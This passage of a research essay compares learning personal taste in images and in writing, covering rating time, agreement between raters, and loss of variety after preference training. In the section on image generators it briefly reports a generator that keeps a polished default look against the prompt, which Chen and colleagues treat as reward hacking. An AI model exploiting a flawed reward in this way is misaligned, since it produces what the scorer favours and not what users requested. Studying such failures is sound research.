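| Two 500-word stories | 4.2 minutes | 14 | 1.4 |
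| Two 3,000-word stories | 25 minutes | 2.4 | 0.2 |

Judging pictures yields about seven times as much information per hour as judging short passages, and nearly 140 times as much as judging 3,000-word stories. For short passages to match pictures, people would have to repeat only about 57% of their choices between pictures while still repeating 68% of their choices between texts.

The figures in bits are small partly because they measure how well one unreliable choice predicts another. Suppose Ruth has a fixed preference in every pair and follows it 80% of the time. She will make the same choice twice in 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), and each choice will provide 0.28 bits about the preference itself. Measuring information about the preference instead of the next choice nearly triples every figure in the last column but doesn't change the ratios between them.

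### Choices that cost the user no extra time

Image products can also collect choices while people use them. Midjourney makes four pictures for a prompt, and the user selects one. If all four seemed equally likely to be chosen beforehand, and the user would always make the same choice, that choice provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. It takes no extra time, since the user was going to look at the pictures anyway.

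HPDv3, the dataset behind the reward model HPSv3, includes 331,955 Midjourney images with such selections. At four pictures per prompt, that is about 83,000 selections, which contain at most 166,000 bits. A developer can turn each selection into three preference pairs, with the chosen picture beating each of the others, but the three pairs together contain at most 2 bits because they come from one decision. Ma and colleagues used these selections to learn average taste. A company that knows which user made each selection could use the same kind of data for personalization.

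A chat user usually sees only one answer. If the user accepts a story, the developer doesn't know whether they would have preferred another. If they ask for a new version, the developer learns that something was wrong but not what. If the chatbot showed four 300-word stories instead, they would take about five minutes to read, and most people would probably stop at the first one they found acceptable.

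*Contrastive ESA* (2026) suggests a similar limit for machine translations. Annotators judged each translation faster when they saw two side by side instead of one, but adding a third or fourth saved no more time per translation. They said they could handle between two and four at once. *K-Sort Arena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets users compare three or more images at a time, because people take in images faster than text. Ranking four images settles six pairwise comparisons and provides up to log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits of information.

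In simulations, K-Sort Arena's ranking of generators settled 16.3 times as fast as one based on Elo, a rating system from chess that compares two competitors at a time. Only part of this gain comes from showing more images at once, since the method also chooses better match-ups and tracks how uncertain each score is. K-Sort Arena measures which generator people prefer overall, and learning one user's taste takes a different set of comparisons.

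### Asking better questions

Choosing pairs carefully can partly make up for how slow reading is. Gwern rated 5,445 pairs of pictures to personalize Midjourney's generator, which would take nearly 17 hours at 11 seconds a pair. He felt he gained little after about the first 400. Many of the pairs were random, such as a swimsuit photograph against an abstract painting, so his choice could have depended on the subject, the medium or the colours. He recommends comparing pictures that are similar except in style, and asking only about pairs where the model's prediction of the user's choice is uncertain.

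A choice provides less information when the model can already predict it. Assuming the user's choices are perfectly reliable, a choice provides 1 bit if the model gives each option a 50% chance, but less than 0.29 bits on average if it gives one option a 95% chance. Replacing such predictable pairs with uncertain ones can therefore make each choice about 3.5 times as informative. Gwern guesses that 50 well-chosen comparisons might have worked better than over 1,500 of those he was given.

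A gain of 3.5 times would offset half of the sevenfold gap for short passages, but very little of the gap for long stories. Developers of image generators can also choose better pairs, which would restore the original ratio. But the ratio matters less if a model needs only a few choices. If 400 pairs are enough, Ruth needs 73 minutes for pictures and over eight hours for short passages. If 50 are enough, she needs nine minutes for pictures and about an hour for passages, which is reasonable to ask of someone who will use the model often.

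A model's prediction of Ruth's choice may also be uncertain for two reasons. The model may not yet have learned whether she likes dry dialogue, in which case her choice is informative. Or it may have correctly learned that she hardly cares which of two stories she gets, in which case her choice is close to a coin toss. Asking how strongly she prefers one can help separate the two cases. Signs of hesitation may help too. Papadopoulos and colleagues used the number of times people looked back and forth between two pictures to predict whether they felt confident in their choice. The predictions were right in 66% of trials, compared with 55% for always giving the more common answer.

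Readers can also provide more detail about each text. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, annotators chose the better answer and marked phrases they liked or disliked. This took 455 seconds per pair of answers, only 9% longer than the choice alone. A language model then rewrote the disliked phrases one at a time, and the researchers treated each new version as better than the one before. This produced about 10 training pairs instead of one.

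This doesn't mean the annotators provided 10 times as much information, because they never judged the rewritten versions and the pairs from one answer share most of their text. But a marked phrase shows where the problem is. If Ruth marks the reconciliation between father and son, the developer learns much more about her objection than if she only says she prefers another story. Users of writing tools provide similar evidence whenever they delete or rewrite a sentence, which also takes them no extra time.

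### What quick choices miss

The information formula measures whether people are consistent, not whether their choices reflect what they would like after a longer look. A rater who always picks the shinier picture provides a full bit every time, even if she would soon tire of having it on her wall. Gwern had to force himself not to choose the glossy but unoriginal picture, especially after many comparisons. Collecting more choices does not remove this bias, because each new choice shares it. The speed of image comparisons therefore clearly helps in learning first impressions, but helps less in learning which pictures someone will still like a month later.

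Researchers who study stories have to choose between short excerpts and long reading times. Chung and colleagues used 150-word passages and deliberately left out qualities such as narrative arcs, which only appear in longer texts. Ruth's judgments of such passages could show that she likes dry dialogue, but probably not that she dislikes neat reconciliations, since most excerpts don't include the ending.

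*SWAG* (2024), a method for generating long stories, used complete stories of up to 5,000 words but told raters to skim them and spend at most ten minutes on each. That is at least 500 words a minute for the longest stories, about twice the normal reading speed. Skimming may be enough to follow the plot, but a reader at that speed will miss much of the style. A developer could have Ruth judge plot separately by comparing two-sentence synopses, which would take her a few seconds. She would still have to read the finished story to judge whether the plot is well told.

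Slow reading is a bigger obstacle to personalization than to learning average taste. A developer who wants to know what most readers like can divide the work among thousands of people or use existing votes, as Fein and colleagues did with Reddit. Only Ruth can provide evidence of her own taste. But once she has provided enough to train a reward model, the model can score thousands of new stories without her reading them.

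Speed also can't explain why a generator produces nothing Ruth likes, or why two models trained on equal numbers of choices differ in accuracy. It can explain why learning a person's taste in whole stories takes so much of their time. Reading 100 pairs of short passages takes an afternoon, but 100 pairs of 3,000-word stories would take Ruth 42 hours.

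## Do people agree more about images than about writing?

When people disagree about a picture or a text, repeat ratings can show how much of the disagreement comes from private taste and how much from carelessness or passing moods. To measure this, psychologists treat each rating as a sum:

rating = person's usual level + shared taste + private taste + noise

A person's usual level is how high or low they score pictures overall, which has no effect on which of two pictures they would choose. Shared taste is how far a picture's average rating lies above or below the average for all the pictures. Private taste is one person's lasting departure from the picture's average, and noise is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. Researchers measure the size of each part by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If everyone rates each picture only once, private taste can't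 be separated from noise. A second round of ratings makes it possible to separate them, because private taste persists between rounds while noise changes.

### The limit for a universal scorer

A reward model with no information about who is choosing can at best learn shared taste perfectly. If s is the shared fraction of stable taste, the average correlation between such a universal scorer and individual people has a limit:

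s = shared variance / (shared variance + private variance)

average correlation with a person's stable taste ≤ √s

To see why, set the total variance of a person's stable taste to 1 and take a scorer that knows every picture's average. The scorer and the person vary together only through the shared part, so their covariance is s. The scorer's standard deviation is √s and the person's is 1. Dividing the covariance by both gives s / √s, or √s. No other universal scorer can do better on average, because private tastes cancel out over the whole population and leave only the scorer's match with the shared part. (This assumes that everyone's ratings are about equally spread out.)

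If a quarter of stable taste is shared, the limit is 0.5, and if 64% is shared, it is 0.8. People with conventional tastes can match the scorer better than this, but others then match it worse. The stable tastes of two people correlate at only s, which is lower than √s because both people have private tastes.

Noise lowers all these figures. If two people's actual ratings correlate at r on average, a universal scorer's average correlation with one person's ratings cannot exceed about √r.

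### Faces, landscapes and art

Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, correlated each viewer's ratings of several kinds of picture with the average ratings of all the other viewers. The correlation averaged 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes, 0.38 to 0.40 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks, according to Isik and Vessel (2019), in *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*. A universal scorer can do little better than the average of many other viewers, so these figures are close to the highest average correlation it could reach with individual viewers' ratings.

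In a second experiment, the same people rated both landscapes and the outsides of buildings. They agreed more about the landscapes, but each person was equally consistent about both, so the extra disagreement about buildings came from private taste, not noise. Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes matter to everyone in similar ways, while people judge buildings and art through their own varied experiences. If so, people may agree more about Ruth's harbour when the generator draws a realistic coastline at dawn than when it draws a stylized painting of the same place.

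Isik and Vessel found agreement values between 0.31 and 0.54 for 30-second videos of landscapes and dance. The landscape videos produced less agreement than landscape photographs had. Agreement was similar for the two kinds of video, but the researchers had picked the clips with that aim. Viewers also reported their enjoyment continuously, and at some moments one person's enjoyment rose while another's fell.

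In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016), 95 women in Vienna rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, then rated them all again a week later. Among those who rated by their own taste, private taste made up about 75% of stable taste for the paintings and 40% for the faces. The exact figures depend on whether a person's tendency to rate high or low overall counts as taste. Without that tendency, the figures are 74% and 36%, so the limit √s is about 0.50 for the paintings and 0.80 for the faces.

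These percentages also depend on which pictures the researchers choose. If all the paintings were about equally popular, a study would find little shared taste, and private taste would seem to dominate. Leder and colleagues reduced this problem by using earlier ratings to select both popular and unpopular pictures. Two images made from the same prompt are closer to being equally popular, since both show the same subject, such as a harbour at dawn. People may therefore agree less about such pairs than about a mixed collection of photographs, unless one image has obvious faults.

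About half of the women were instead asked to rate the pictures as other people would. This barely increased the shared part of the ratings for paintings, but it increased the noise. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for paintings. People apparently know what others find attractive in a face but know much less about what others like in abstract art. A developer who tells annotators to ignore their own taste may therefore get less reliable judgements without much more agreement.

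### Why averages hide disagreement

In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* (Brielmann and Pelli, 2019), 757 people each rated the beauty of 225 photographs from OASIS, a set of 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes. The photographs' average ratings from two random halves of the group correlated at 0.976, but the ratings of two individuals correlated at only 0.40 on average.

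Both figures can be true because averaging cancels private taste along with noise. If two people's ratings correlate at r, the reliability of an average over n people is:

reliability = n · r / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

With r = 0.40 and 70 people in each half, this gives a reliability of 0.98. Likewise, two people's ratings of the abstract paintings correlated at about 0.20, but the group's reliability was 0.92. A developer can therefore collect very reliable average scores for pictures that people strongly disagree about.

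To separate private taste from noise, Brielmann and Pelli had another 59 people rate 45 of the photographs twice. They concluded that 19% of the variance in ratings was shared taste, 58% was private taste and 23% was noise. However, they got these figures by squaring correlations, which makes shared taste look smaller. In the sum at the start of this section, the correlation between two people's ratings already equals the shared fraction, once their usual levels are left out. Without squaring, about 40% of the variance is shared taste, 48% is private taste and 12% is noise. In the main experiment, the photographs' average scores explained 36% of the variance in individual ratings, or 42% after removing differences in people's usual levels, which supports the larger figure for shared taste.

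The noise estimate may be too low, since people rated the photographs twice in one short study and could have remembered some of their answers. The women in Vienna had a week between ratings, which gave them more time to forget.

The table uses the unsquared figures for the photographs and Leder and colleagues' variances for the faces and paintings. The last column gives the limit for a scorer that has a perfect model of one person's stable taste. This limit is below 1 because even this scorer can't predict noise.

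| Pictures | Correlation between two people | Limit for a universal scorer | Limit for a personal scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's faces | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| OASIS photographs | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Abstract paintings | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

Personalization could roughly double the correlation for abstract paintings but raise it by only about a quarter for faces. It could help most where people agree least, because each person in these studies was fairly consistent in their own judgments of all three kinds of picture.

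### Agreement about poems

Studies of poetry also find strong private tastes, but few separate them from noise. In *Individual Ratings of Vividness Predict Aesthetic Appeal in Poetry* (Belfi, Vessel and Starr, 2017), online participants read haiku and sonnets and rated their appeal, the vividness of their imagery and the emotions in them. Participants disagreed strongly about which poems were appealing but generally agreed about whether a poem's emotions were positive or negative. Vividness best predicted how much a reader enjoyed a poem, though readers may differ about which poems are vivid.

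This difference matters because a reward model can learn to recognize a poem's mood without learning who will like the poem. Ruth and her neighbour could agree that the reconciliation on the quay is warm and hopeful, and that could be why the neighbour likes the story and Ruth doesn't.

A fairly simple measure of a poem's emotional tone can predict a good part of its general appeal, at least within one author's work. *On Elementary Affective Decisions* (Jacobs, Hofmann and Kinder, 2016) describes a study of 57 poems by the German writer Hans Magnus Enzensberger. The pleasantness and arousal of each poem's words, taken from published ratings, explained 47% of the variance in how much readers liked the poems.

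The best figures on agreement come from Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*. They had 205 students each write a three-line poem on a science fiction theme in ten minutes. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity. The reliability of the average rating was 0.832 for the poets and 0.935 for the students. The students' figure is higher only because there were more of them. For ten students, it would be 0.575.

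Working backwards with the reliability formula gives a correlation of about 0.33 between two poets' ratings and about 0.12 between two students'. This limits a universal scorer to about 0.57 for the poets and 0.35 for the students. The students' figure is close to the 0.31 that Vessel and colleagues found for artworks. By this measure, ordinary readers disagree about short poems roughly as much as ordinary viewers disagree about art.

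The comparison is loose, because the students judged creativity, and a person can find a poem creative without liking it. Each rater also scored each poem only once. Some of the students, who were rating more than 200 amateur poems for course credit, may have stopped paying attention. The poets may have agreed more because they read more carefully, or because they had learned similar standards. The researchers recruited them through a website for alumni of a poetry workshop, so they had all had the same kind of training.

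The poets' and students' average scores correlated at only 0.216. Both averages were fairly reliable, so noise can't explain much of the disagreement. The two groups must have had different ideas of creativity, so a scorer trained on the poets' average would predict the students' average poorly, and a single student's scores even less accurately.

In an older and more famous study from the 1920s, the critic I. A. Richards gave 13 poems of varying quality to about 100 literature students and asked them to write down their impressions. He concluded that each reader had reached a different verdict, but he did no statistical analysis. Jacobs and colleagues report that a later reanalysis, together with two new studies of the same poems, found significant agreement on 37 of 40 scales and very high agreement on liking.

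The reanalysis refutes Richards's claim that readers share nothing, but "significant" only means that the agreement was too large to be chance. "Very high" may also describe the reliability of the group's average rating rather than the agreement between individual readers. If two readers' ratings correlated at 0.10, the average of 100 readers would still have a reliability of 0.92. So Richards's hundred verdicts and the reanalysis could both be nearly right.

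### Agreement in preference datasets

Developers usually report agreement about pairs, not correlations between ratings. For LiteraryTaste's 150-word passages, kappa is 0.14. When both options are equally popular overall, chance agreement is 50%, so:

agreement = 0.50 + 0.14 × 0.50 = 0.57

Two readers therefore make the same choice about 57% of the time. A clear majority can prefer one passage even when agreement is this close to the 50% expected from coin-tossing. If a share p of people prefer one passage, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². When people split 73 to 27, as they did over the two harbours, two of them agree only 61% of the time. An agreement of 57% corresponds to a split of about 69 to 31.

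The split also sets a limit on accuracy, since a universal scorer can do no better than always choosing the majority's favourite. With chance agreement at 50%, the limit is:

highest accuracy = (1 + √κ) / 2

As in √s, the square root appears because the person has private taste and the scorer does not. The formula is exact when all pairs are equally divisive. Otherwise, the true limit is lower.

The table shows the results of this formula for several datasets. Ma and colleagues put agreement at 59.9% for HPDv2 and 76.5% for their HPDv3. For ImageReward, annotators agreed with each other about 65% of the time. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT, who mostly judged which answer was more helpful, agreed about 73% of the time.

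| Dataset | What people compared | Agreement | Highest accuracy for a universal scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteraryTaste | Literary passages | 57% | 69% |
| HPDv2 | Images | 60% | 72% |
| ImageReward | Images | 65% | 77% |
| InstructGPT | Answers to instructions | 73% | 84% |
| HPDv3 | Images | 77% | 87% |

Pick-a-Pic has no comparable figure for agreement between users because each user judged images for their own prompts. The nearest equivalent comes from Kirstain and colleagues' friends and coworkers, who scored 68.0% at predicting users' choices. Guessing would score 56.8%.

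Literary passages have the lowest agreement in the table, but the other text dataset has higher agreement than two of the three image datasets. Agreement in HPDv2, an image dataset, is closer to that in LiteraryTaste than to that in HPDv3. Agreement therefore seems to depend at least as much on what people compare and how developers choose the raters and pairs as on the medium.

The overall agreement figure of 60% for HPDv2 is hard to reconcile with the 93% and 66% that the dataset's developers reported for two pairs of generators, so the two teams may have calculated agreement differently. HPSv3's accuracy of 85.4% on HPDv2 also exceeds the limit of 72%. This is possible if the test labels are majority verdicts, which are easier to predict than one person's choices.

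### How selection raises agreement

Developers can raise agreement without changing anyone's mind, for example by screening raters. Suppose half of all candidates match professional artists' verdicts on 90% of image pairs and the other half on 70%, and each person's disagreements with the artists are independent of everyone else's. Two randomly chosen candidates would agree on 68% of pairs. If all of them took HPDv3's entry exam, nearly all of the first group would pass but only about a quarter of the second, and agreement among those who passed would be 76%. That is almost exactly HPDv3's figure, but the numbers in this example are invented.

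Some of this gain may come from excluding people with unusual tastes rather than careless people. OpenAI also screened its InstructGPT labellers partly by how well they agreed with the researchers, so this problem isn't limited to images.

Developers can also raise agreement by dropping pairs that split people almost evenly. If half the pairs split people 60 to 40 and the other half 90 to 10, two people agree on 52% of the first kind and 82% of the second, or 67% overall. Dropping the first kind raises agreement to 82%. HPDv3's 76.5% agreement was probably measured before this filter, because pairs with majorities of at least 90% would produce agreement of at least 82%. That 76.5% does include the effect of the exam.

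Obvious differences in correctness also raise agreement. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to follow precise instructions about counts and positions, then had annotators compare its pictures with the original generator's. The annotators agreed 83.8% of the time on 160 ordinary prompts. Many of these prompts came from tests of whether a picture contains the right objects or lettering, so people could often agree without having similar taste.

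LiteraryTaste used much lighter screening than HPDv3, which probably lowers its agreement. A fair comparison would use the same kind of raters and the same method of choosing pairs for images and writing.

### The same ideas as text and as pictures

*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison. In its test, Ekphrasis, language models invent an idea for a picture and describe it in 100 to 140 words. One task is to express the passing of time without using a clock. People compared some of these descriptions as text. The researchers then had an image generator draw a selection of them, and people compared the pictures without seeing the words.

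Two annotators agreed about 74% of the time on the text and 82% on the pictures (kappa was 0.596 and 0.690, respectively). The difference is in the expected direction, but it is fairly small, and several features of the experiment favoured agreement on the pictures.

Annotators judged the text separately on how useful an idea was, how clearly they could picture it, and how well it avoided clichés, but for the pictures they made one overall choice. The text pairs deliberately included close calls and trade-offs, such as a vivid idea against a more original one. The researchers also removed the pictures that failed to show the original idea, about a quarter of the total. The two sets came from the same tasks, but people were not making the same judgement about the same pairs.

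The agreement about text is perhaps more surprising than the gap, because it is far higher than in LiteraryTaste even though both studies used short texts. Luo and colleagues' annotators used written criteria and compared models of very different ability, while LiteraryTaste's readers chose what they liked. People can agree fairly well about writing when they judge it against a stated purpose. But knowing which idea people agree fits a brief does little to help a developer predict which story they would choose to read.

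### When disagreement helps personalization

People may agree somewhat more about images than about literary writing, but the evidence for a general difference is weak. In most of these comparisons, agreement differs more between faces and abstract paintings than between images and text. Low agreement would explain only part of the supposed difficulty of optimizing text for taste. It limits how well a universal scorer can predict each person's taste, but it gives a personal scorer more room to improve on the universal one, provided the disagreement is stable.

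A rough calculation for LiteraryTaste shows how much depends on this condition. If each choice is coded as +1 or −1, the variance is 1 when both options are equally popular. Agreement of 57% between people then means that 14% of the variance is shared (2 × 0.57 − 1). Estimating the private part also requires knowing how often a reader repeats a choice. The closest figure is the 68% for repeated choices between chatbot answers. If it also held for literary passages, 36% of the variance would be repeatable (2 × 0.68 − 1). Subtracting the shared 14% would leave 22% for private taste, and the remaining 64% of the total would be noise.

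A universal scorer could then predict at most 69% of choices, and a personal scorer at most 80%. But the true repeat rate could be from 57% to 79%. At 57%, readers would agree with themselves no more often than with each other, so a personal scorer could do no better than a universal one. At 79%, the limit for a personal scorer would be 88%.

Noise alone probably doesn't explain readers' disagreement in LiteraryTaste, because Chung and colleagues' models of individual readers predicted choices better than their model of the whole group. To be more certain, a developer could mix 20 repeated pairs into each reader's session. This would add about 25 minutes at the average reading speed and show which readers have tastes stable enough for a model to learn.

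## Does preference training narrow text more than images?

Even a perfect model of Ruth's taste can choose only from what the generator produces. If preference training has made nearly every harbour story end with an embrace on the quay, the taste model will just pick the best-written version of that ending. If mode collapse is worse in text than in images, it will also limit personalization more in text.

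*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a paper on the diversity of language models' output, distinguishes narrowing within one model from narrowing across models. A single model's repeated answers to the same prompt converge on the same ideas, so Ruth gains little by asking for another version. Models from different developers also give similar answers, so switching models doesn't help her much.

Researchers usually measure the diversity of both text and images with embeddings. They collect many outputs for one prompt and compute the cosine similarity of each pair of embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity. For pictures, researchers use embeddings from image networks such as DINOv2, or the Vendi score, which estimates how many different pictures a set contains. The score is 1 for ten identical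 pictures and 10 for ten with nothing in common. Researchers can't tell from these numbers alone what has become alike, because two stories can have similar embeddings if they share a plot, a style or only a subject.

### How a liking for the familiar becomes collapse

A little algebra puts the objective of preference fine-tuning in a more revealing form, where π₀ is again the starting model:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*), where π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

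Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in π\* add up to one, and it doesn't depend on π. KL is never negative and is zero only when the two generators are identical, so π\* is the best possible generator.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add an assumption about the people who supply the preferences. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. The starting model gives familiar text a high probability, so its log-probability can stand in for familiarity:

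r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π₀(y | x)

Here r_true is the real quality of the text and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for π\* gives:

π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

The last factor is the same for equally good outputs, so it cancels. That leaves only the exponent, which is greater than 1 whenever α is positive.

Suppose the starting model writes three equally good types of harbour story. Half end in a reconciliation, 30% reveal a family secret, and 20% are the dry kind that Ruth likes. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 3. Cubing the three probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which rescale to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. (This treats each type as a single output.) Dry stories fall from one in five to one in twenty, although no rater thought they were worse. Hiring more raters wouldn't help if they all have the same bias.

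Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers from HelpSteer, a collection of rated chatbot answers. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. But equally correct answers can still differ in quality, and the more probable answer in a pair may also have been clearer.

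These values of α also can't go straight into the formula, because the researchers used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a 400-token story, an α of 0.57 on the average equals 0.57/400 on the whole text, which gives an exponent of about 1.01 at β = 0.1. The test therefore supports the direction of the effect, but not an exponent near 3.

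Errors in the reward model can break ties too. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 chatbot answers. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less well among answers of similar quality. Some decline is inevitable because small differences are harder to predict, but fine-tuning still uses these scores. If two equally good stories get scores that differ by 0.3, then at β = 0.1 the ideal tuned model writes the higher-scoring one about 20 times as often as the other.

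This algebra applies equally to images, so it gives no reason to expect more collapse in text. A difference would have to come from the raters, the reward models or the way developers train the models.

### How much variety language models lose

Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured how diversity changed during the training of Tulu 3, a family of open models whose developers published a version after each stage. They had a 70-billion-parameter version continue poems. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and to 10.8% after DPO, a form of preference training. Each stage roughly halved diversity, but in percentage points most of the loss came before preference training.

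Some of the early loss of diversity may be harmless, because a base model often produces off-topic text, which counts as diversity. Supervised fine-tuning also doesn't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that it can leave the output too varied or not varied enough, depending on the model and the data.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also show what a collapsed model writes when asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three stories they print, a woman called Elara has vanished and a man called Liam is left among her things. One version has a note on the fridge and another a half-read book, but the plot is the same.

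Jiang and colleagues looked for this on a larger scale. They had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests from real chats, 50 times per request. The average similarity among a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description.

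Two answers to the same request can have a similarity above 0.8 even if their ideas differ, because they share a subject and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that such pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. They point out that Jiang and colleagues compared their pairs only with pairs of answers to different requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so there is real repetition, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

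The two teams also disagree about the study's best-known example, metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues described two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample from 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers used a river and the rest used many different metaphors. The answers were still highly concentrated, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team measured how often people would do so now.

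*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' answers to standard creativity tests resemble each other considerably more than people's answers do, even after allowing for differences in structure. Finished language models therefore seem narrower than people on such tests. But neither this study nor Jiang and colleagues' compares models before and after preference training, so neither shows how much of the narrowing that training caused.

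*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), a study from Meta, compared models with people on values rather than style. The researchers asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between prepared answers to everyday requests. Some answers reflected traditional or secular values, and others stressed security or self-expression. People's choices varied widely within each country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preference scores. On average, 15% of sets of four answers from the same model included a traditional answer, and 30% included one that stressed security. Raising the temperature did not reliably add variety, because more random wording doesn't necessarily produce different values.

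### How much variety image generators lose

Image generators also lose variety when developers train them by reinforcement learning. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) compares a generator before and after training with Flow-GRPO, generating eight pictures for each of 200 prompts. The average distance between the DINOv2 embeddings of two pictures for the same prompt fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24.

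Part of such a fall could be an improvement, since failed pictures fail in many different ways and training removes them. But the correct pictures also became more alike. On the 127 prompts with enough correct pictures, the distance among those pictures fell from 0.34 to 0.24. The prompts tested skills such as drawing a single object or rendering lettering, so the figures don't show how much variety a generator loses when it is rewarded for beauty.

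*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) covers PickScore and HPSv2, rewards that are closer to taste. In all four of its comparisons, GRPO with a KL penalty left more variety than GRPO without one. In one case, the Vendi score was 43.7 with the penalty and 36.9 without it. The penalty lowered the reward in that case but raised it in the other three, so keeping some variety doesn't always lower the reward.

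Image generators also fall back on stock ideas, as language models do with the river of time. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) tests how generators picture abstract concepts. In its examples from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, three pictures of marriage repeat wedding rings and hearts, and three of freedom repeat open arms or released birds. Other generators drew different things, so a user could find some variety by switching generators.

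A more serious problem arises when a generator keeps its usual look after the user asks for another. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for minimalism that produced an oily, overworked picture. A person gave the picture a low score, but HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, gave it a high one. Chen and colleagues treat this as a kind of reward hacking and built a test of 3,200 prompts for it. Each prompt names an identity, style, layout or tone, and the test measures how much the resulting pictures vary.

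Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, wrote 300 prompts for pictures that most people would call ugly, with features such as blur, clashing colours or gloom, and gave them to ten generators. They then tested whether seven scorers could identify which of two pictures better fitted such a prompt. Two of the seven, CLIP and BLIP, had no preference training. BLIP chose correctly in 97% of pairs, PickScore in 85% and HPSv3 in only 38%, which is worse than guessing. BLIP's result shows that the prompts were not too hard for a model of its size. The correct answers came from a large vision-language model, whose answers agreed well with those of 18 people on a sample of 40 images.

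HPSv3 gave Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* a score of 1.73, even with a prompt that asked for Fauvism, the movement of unnatural colour that the painting helped to start. Typical high-scoring images reach about 15. On a poster about the same project, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) report that when a prompt asked for an angry face, HPSv3 scored a happy version higher 81% of the time. Training a generator hard on this score would reward it for brightening Ruth's grey harbour, even if she had asked for grey.

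The generators differed greatly in how well they followed unusual prompts. A version of FLUX trained with DanceGRPO on HPSv2.1 and CLIP did worst. In about 64% of cases, the picture it made for the unusual prompt matched that prompt no better than the picture it made for an ordinary one. Krea's opinionated model did best in the FLUX family, and Google's Nano Banana followed the unusual prompts very well. A generator can therefore have a polished default look and still drop it when a user asks. These tests measure how well a generator follows a prompt, which matters for users who can describe what they want, but they don't measure how much variety a user gets from a single prompt.

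Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) found in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* that image scorers also favour typical subjects. They built 45,400 pairs of pictures in which the more typical one gets one detail wrong. For example, one prompt describes a pond scene with an unspecified animal and a single small branch in the background. The correct picture shows a cockroach, and the other shows a cat but has the wrong branch. Many widely used scorers, including reward models, often preferred the typical but wrong picture, while people were more likely to choose the correct one.

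For text, Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace the bias to the raters, but here the scorers have a bias that people mostly don't share. That bias may come from the web images used to train their underlying networks, in which cats near ponds are more common than cockroaches. But the test was about which picture matched the prompt, and people who can recognize the right picture may still prefer to look at the cat. A liking for familiar images could therefore also influence the data used to train reward models.

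### Does text lose more?

Text loses more diversity than images in the most comparable figures available. DPO reduced the diversity of Tulu's poems by 48%, while Flow-GRPO reduced the diversity of pictures by 33%, or 29% among correct pictures. But each figure comes from a single study, and the two studies used different training methods, rewards and amounts of training. The 48% also includes any diversity lost because the model wrote fewer failed poems, while the 29% covers only correct pictures.

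The distance scales for text and images aren't comparable either. The two embeddings respond to different features, so a distance of 0.2 in one has no fixed relation to a distance of 0.2 in the other. Even for text alone, a 48% fall in the average distance between poems doesn't mean there are 48% fewer kinds of poem.

Image generators have one advantage, because their random starting static can move the boats and the quay around even if every picture has the same glossy finish. This only partly preserves variety, since the eight pictures per prompt in the Flow-GRPO study also started from different static and still became more alike. Choosing tokens randomly also gives a language model some variety, but in the stories about Elara it changed the objects in the flat and not the plot.

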